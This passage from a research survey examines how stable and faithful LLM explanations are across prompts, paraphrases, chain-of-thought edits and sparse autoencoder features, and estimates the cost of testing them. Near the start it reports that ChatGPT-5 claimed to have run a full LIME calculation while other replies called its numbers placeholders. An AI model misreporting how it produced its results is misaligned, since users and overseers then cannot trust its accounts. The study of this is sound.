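Teofili and colleagues did not compare the conventional methods' explanations across prompts, so the results show that these methods are more faithful but not that they are more stable. There is some reason to doubt that they are more stable, because CERTA's ranking of fields agreed only weakly with the ranking implied by its scores for single words. The average correlations were 0.15 for ChatGPT-5, 0.21 for Llama and 0.35 for Claude.

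Claude's self-explanations were also far less faithful when its answer was wrong, unless the prompt contained worked examples. Without those examples, the explanations would be least reliable when a user needs them to catch a mistake. The other two models' explanations were almost equally faithful for right and wrong answers.

When Teofili and colleagues asked the models how they had calculated their scores, ChatGPT-5 mostly described a full LIME calculation, but some of its replies called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb and said it had not run LIME. Llama described different procedures for different records. In *Mind the Gap*, which covers three classification tasks and models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, self-explanations likewise largely agreed with human judgment but did not fully follow the models' decision process.

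### Using self-explanations to narrow the search

The conventional methods need so many queries that Teofili and colleagues call their cost on LLMs prohibitive. Their hybrid, Ellmer, uses the unreliable self-explanations only as hints about where to look:

1. Ask for a self-explanation with each of the three prompts.
2. Take the top *k* features from each, and keep the *k* that appear most often.
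3. Run LEMON, CERTA or MINUN on those features alone.
4. If the resulting importance scores add up to less than 0.5, raise *k* and try again.

For single words, *k* starts at 5. Five words need far fewer samples than the 37 in an average record of the car-parts dataset.

Ellmer's faithfulness differed from CERTA's by only 0.01 on average, and across all conditions the conventional methods had a small but statistically significant lead. Teofili and colleagues report a saving of up to a factor of 10 in their summary, but a factor of 10 to 100 in their detailed results. If the model relies on a word that its self-explanations never rank highly, however, Ellmer gives that word no score unless step 4 happens to add it.

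### Explanations and reasoning in prose

A written explanation contains no scores to correlate, so testers compare the texts. Counting shared words can overstate or understate how similar two explanations are. "Refused because of income, not missed payments" and "refused because of missed payments, not income" get a perfect similarity score because they contain the same words, although they give opposite reasons. "Refused because of missed payments" and "turned down over late instalments" give much the same reason but share no words.

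*RobustExplain* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used mainly such word-based measures to test explanations of shopping recommendations. The study altered each customer's purchase history in five ways, such as adding accidental clicks or shuffling the order, at five strengths. With 20 customers, that gave 500 pairs of explanations for each of four LLMs. The combined similarity averaged 0.51 out of 1, with 0.53 for the largest model and 0.49 for the two smallest.

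The similarity fell by only 1.7 percent from the mildest changes to the most severe. If one stray click changes an explanation about as much as five do, most of the difference is probably ordinary variation in wording between runs. Without repeated runs on an unchanged history, the result provides little evidence about robustness.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which many people read as an explanation. *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) changed the wording of mathematics problems and compared the reasoning of small models before and after. The overall robustness score was between 0.73 and 0.74 for every type of change. The paper warns that this stable score may hide brittle reasoning, because deeper consistency in meaning did not match it. A score that barely varies with the type of change raises the same suspicion here as in the shopping test.

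von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, left the question alone and altered the reasoning midway. The models usually recovered, even from misleading insertions, although some insertions made the reasoning more than three times as long. Merely paraphrasing the reasoning lowered accuracy. Paraphrases removed expressions of doubt, which seem to help models notice errors. So the exact wording of the steps can affect the answer, and a reader who treats two differently worded versions as the same explanation may miss something the model was using. On the other hand, a model that reaches the right answer after someone has inserted a false step can't have depended on every step it wrote.

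### Explanations from features inside the model

Some researchers explain an LLM by its internal state instead of its input. At each token, that state is a list of thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list as a combination of features from a much larger set, with only a few active at once. People name each feature after the texts that activate it, such as "debt" or "legal language". The active features serve as the explanation.

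Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, asked whether a feature also responds to new texts like the ones that gave it its name. They had a language model write such texts. Many features with a clear meaning often failed to respond, and human readers confirmed that the new texts really did resemble the old ones. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, applied the idea to paraphrases:

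$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\; \mathbb{P}_{x' \sim \text{Para}(x)}\big[A_i(x') = 1\big]$$

$A_i(x) = 1$ means that feature *i* is active on text $x$, and $x'$ is a paraphrase of $x$. The sensitivity $S_i$ is the chance that feature *i* is active on $x'$ if it is active on $x$.

The autoencoders in this study keep only the *k* highest-scoring features. In GPT-2, a small early language model, rare features (those active on at most 5 percent of texts) stayed active in 65 percent of paraphrases with a small autoencoder and *k* = 32, and in 58 percent with a larger one and *k* = 128. Common features (those active on more than half of all texts) stayed active at least 95 percent of the time. This comparison overstates the stability of common features, because they would often be active on an unrelated text too. For rare features, even 58 percent is far above chance.

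The cause is the cut-off. One rare feature ranked 128th on the original sentence and 155th on the paraphrase, so a small change in its score removed it from the explanation. The top-*k* overlap of two saliency maps has the same weakness. When Huang, Jiang and colleagues varied *k* and the total number of features separately, raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while changing the total number had little effect. That last result seems at odds with the finding by Tian and colleagues that sensitivity declines as autoencoders get wider, though they averaged over all features and tested seven types of autoencoder.

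For GPT-2, a new training objective raised the sensitivity of rare features on fresh texts from 0.467 to 0.555, but it brought no improvement on the larger Gemma 2 9B. Losing a feature is not always a fault, because a feature that responds to one particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word.

Features near the cut-off may also explain a result from Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They replaced one word of a text with a synonym, and did this 50 times. On average, only 66 to 73 percent of the active features stayed the same. But none of the individual features they had singled out, the most and least active ones, switched on or off. Someone who reads only the strongest few features would probably notice little change.

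With replacements found by search, the overlap fell to between 20 and 30 percent, about the level of unrelated texts. To see whether the LLM or the autoencoder caused the drop, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the LLM's internal state to detect one broad property, such as positive sentiment. After the replacements, the classifier missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. This is weak evidence that the autoencoder was responsible, since the LLM's state could have changed in many ways that leave one broad property intact.

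In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) compared types of perturbation on 1,000 prompts, using 27 autoencoders for eight LLMs. For every autoencoder, adding irrelevant context or a different format around a request shifted the features more than small edits to wording or punctuation did. The average shift was about three times as large, calculated from their normalised scores. The features they selected also moved in the same direction on new variants 95 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for randomly chosen features. Much of the change is therefore a systematic response to the format, and a test that varied only punctuation would have missed most of it.

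### Same model, different features

Features can change even when the prompt and the LLM stay the same. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Paulo and Belrose that two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B from different random seeds shared only about 30 percent of their features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that fail to reappear still lie in subspaces that do reappear. Similarly, a pair of arrows pointing north and east can describe the same flat sheet of paper as a pair pointing north-east and south-east. An explanation that refers to the subspace would therefore be stable even where the individual features are not.

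In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) changed an LLM's internals without changing its behaviour. If a rotation turns the internal state (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), and the next layer's weights undo the rotation, every output stays the same. But an explanation that attributed the output to the first number alone would then attribute it equally to both.

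Karasan tested a statistical procedure that counts the important components of the internal state and uses them to judge whether a retrieved text contains the evidence for an answer. The rotations changed that judgment in a median of 26 percent of cases. Rerunning the procedure with new random seeds but no rotation changed none of 1,200 judgments.

The result applies directly to explanations that name individual neurons. For sparse autoencoders it matters less than it may seem. If the state $h$ becomes $Rh$, where $R$ is the rotation, and the autoencoder's weights $W$ become $WR^\top$, then

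$$WR^\top R h = W h$$

so every feature keeps its score. The features can change only if someone trains a new autoencoder on the rotated model, and new training runs produce different features anyway. Karasan's test is still useful as a check on any new internal explanation, because the right answer is known in advance: nothing should change. Kindermans and colleagues used the same logic when they shifted an image's pixel values.

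### What fifty paraphrases cost

Suppose a bank wants to attribute an LLM's decision to the tokens of a 1,000-token loan file, and to repeat this for 50 paraphrases. Removing one token at a time takes 1,001 queries per version, so the original and its paraphrases take 51,051 queries. Each query processes about 1,000 tokens. The table uses a price of one dollar per million tokens and leaves out the cost of the short answers.

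| Method | Queries | Tokens processed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | 51 | 51,000 | 5 cents |
| Removing one of 40 sentences at a time | 2,091 | 2 million | $2 |
| Removing one token at a time | 51,051 | 51 million | $51 |
| The same, with 200 sampled answers per query | 10.2 million | 10.2 billion | $10,200 |

The last row applies if the provider returns answers without probabilities, so that the bank has to estimate each probability by asking repeatedly. For a decision near 50–50, measuring the effect of one token with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 200 answers with the token and 200 without it. This costs much less if the software can process a prompt once and then draw all 200 answers.

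For a tester with access to the model's weights, computing plain gradients would take only 51 forward and backward passes, about as much computation as 150 queries. Checking the paraphrases can then be the slowest step, since a person who spends five minutes on each needs more than four hours.

The computation required limits what researchers can test. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), which compares what influences a model's answer with what influences its explanation, notes that an earlier SHAP-based version of this comparison handled only about 100 examples. Switching to LIME allowed tens of thousands, with some loss of precision.

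### What carries over from images and tables

The central finding that an explanation can change while the answer stays the same also holds for LLMs. Zhang and colleagues saw this in 7 to 13 percent of cases, even after discarding those where the label changed. The results depend on the perturbation at least as much as they do for images, given that flip rates ranged from 2 to 22 percent for the same LLMs and method.

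Correlated features probably cause problems in text as well, since neighbouring words such as "very" and "good" jointly express one sentiment. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A small test on ten sentences compared which of two neighbouring words received more attention in slightly retrained copies of a model, and the order flipped in 14.5 percent of pairs. The paper calls this result preliminary and does not extend its proof to LLMs. The test also measured the effect of retraining the model rather than of changing the text.

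It is still unclear whether other conclusions carry over to LLMs. The upper limits on how much an explanation can change assume that inputs vary continuously within a radius, and paraphrases do not. No published experiment appears to show whether averaging attributions over paraphrases makes them more stable but less faithful, as smoothing can for images, or whether the most stable method on one LLM is also the most stable on others. Few of the tests cover long free-form answers, since most used labels or yes-or-no questions. The LLMs in these stability tests are also much weaker than the strongest ones in use at the end of 2026. In Zhang and colleagues' test, explanations were more stable for larger models, but tied scores may have affected that result, so it is risky to extend the trend to newer models.
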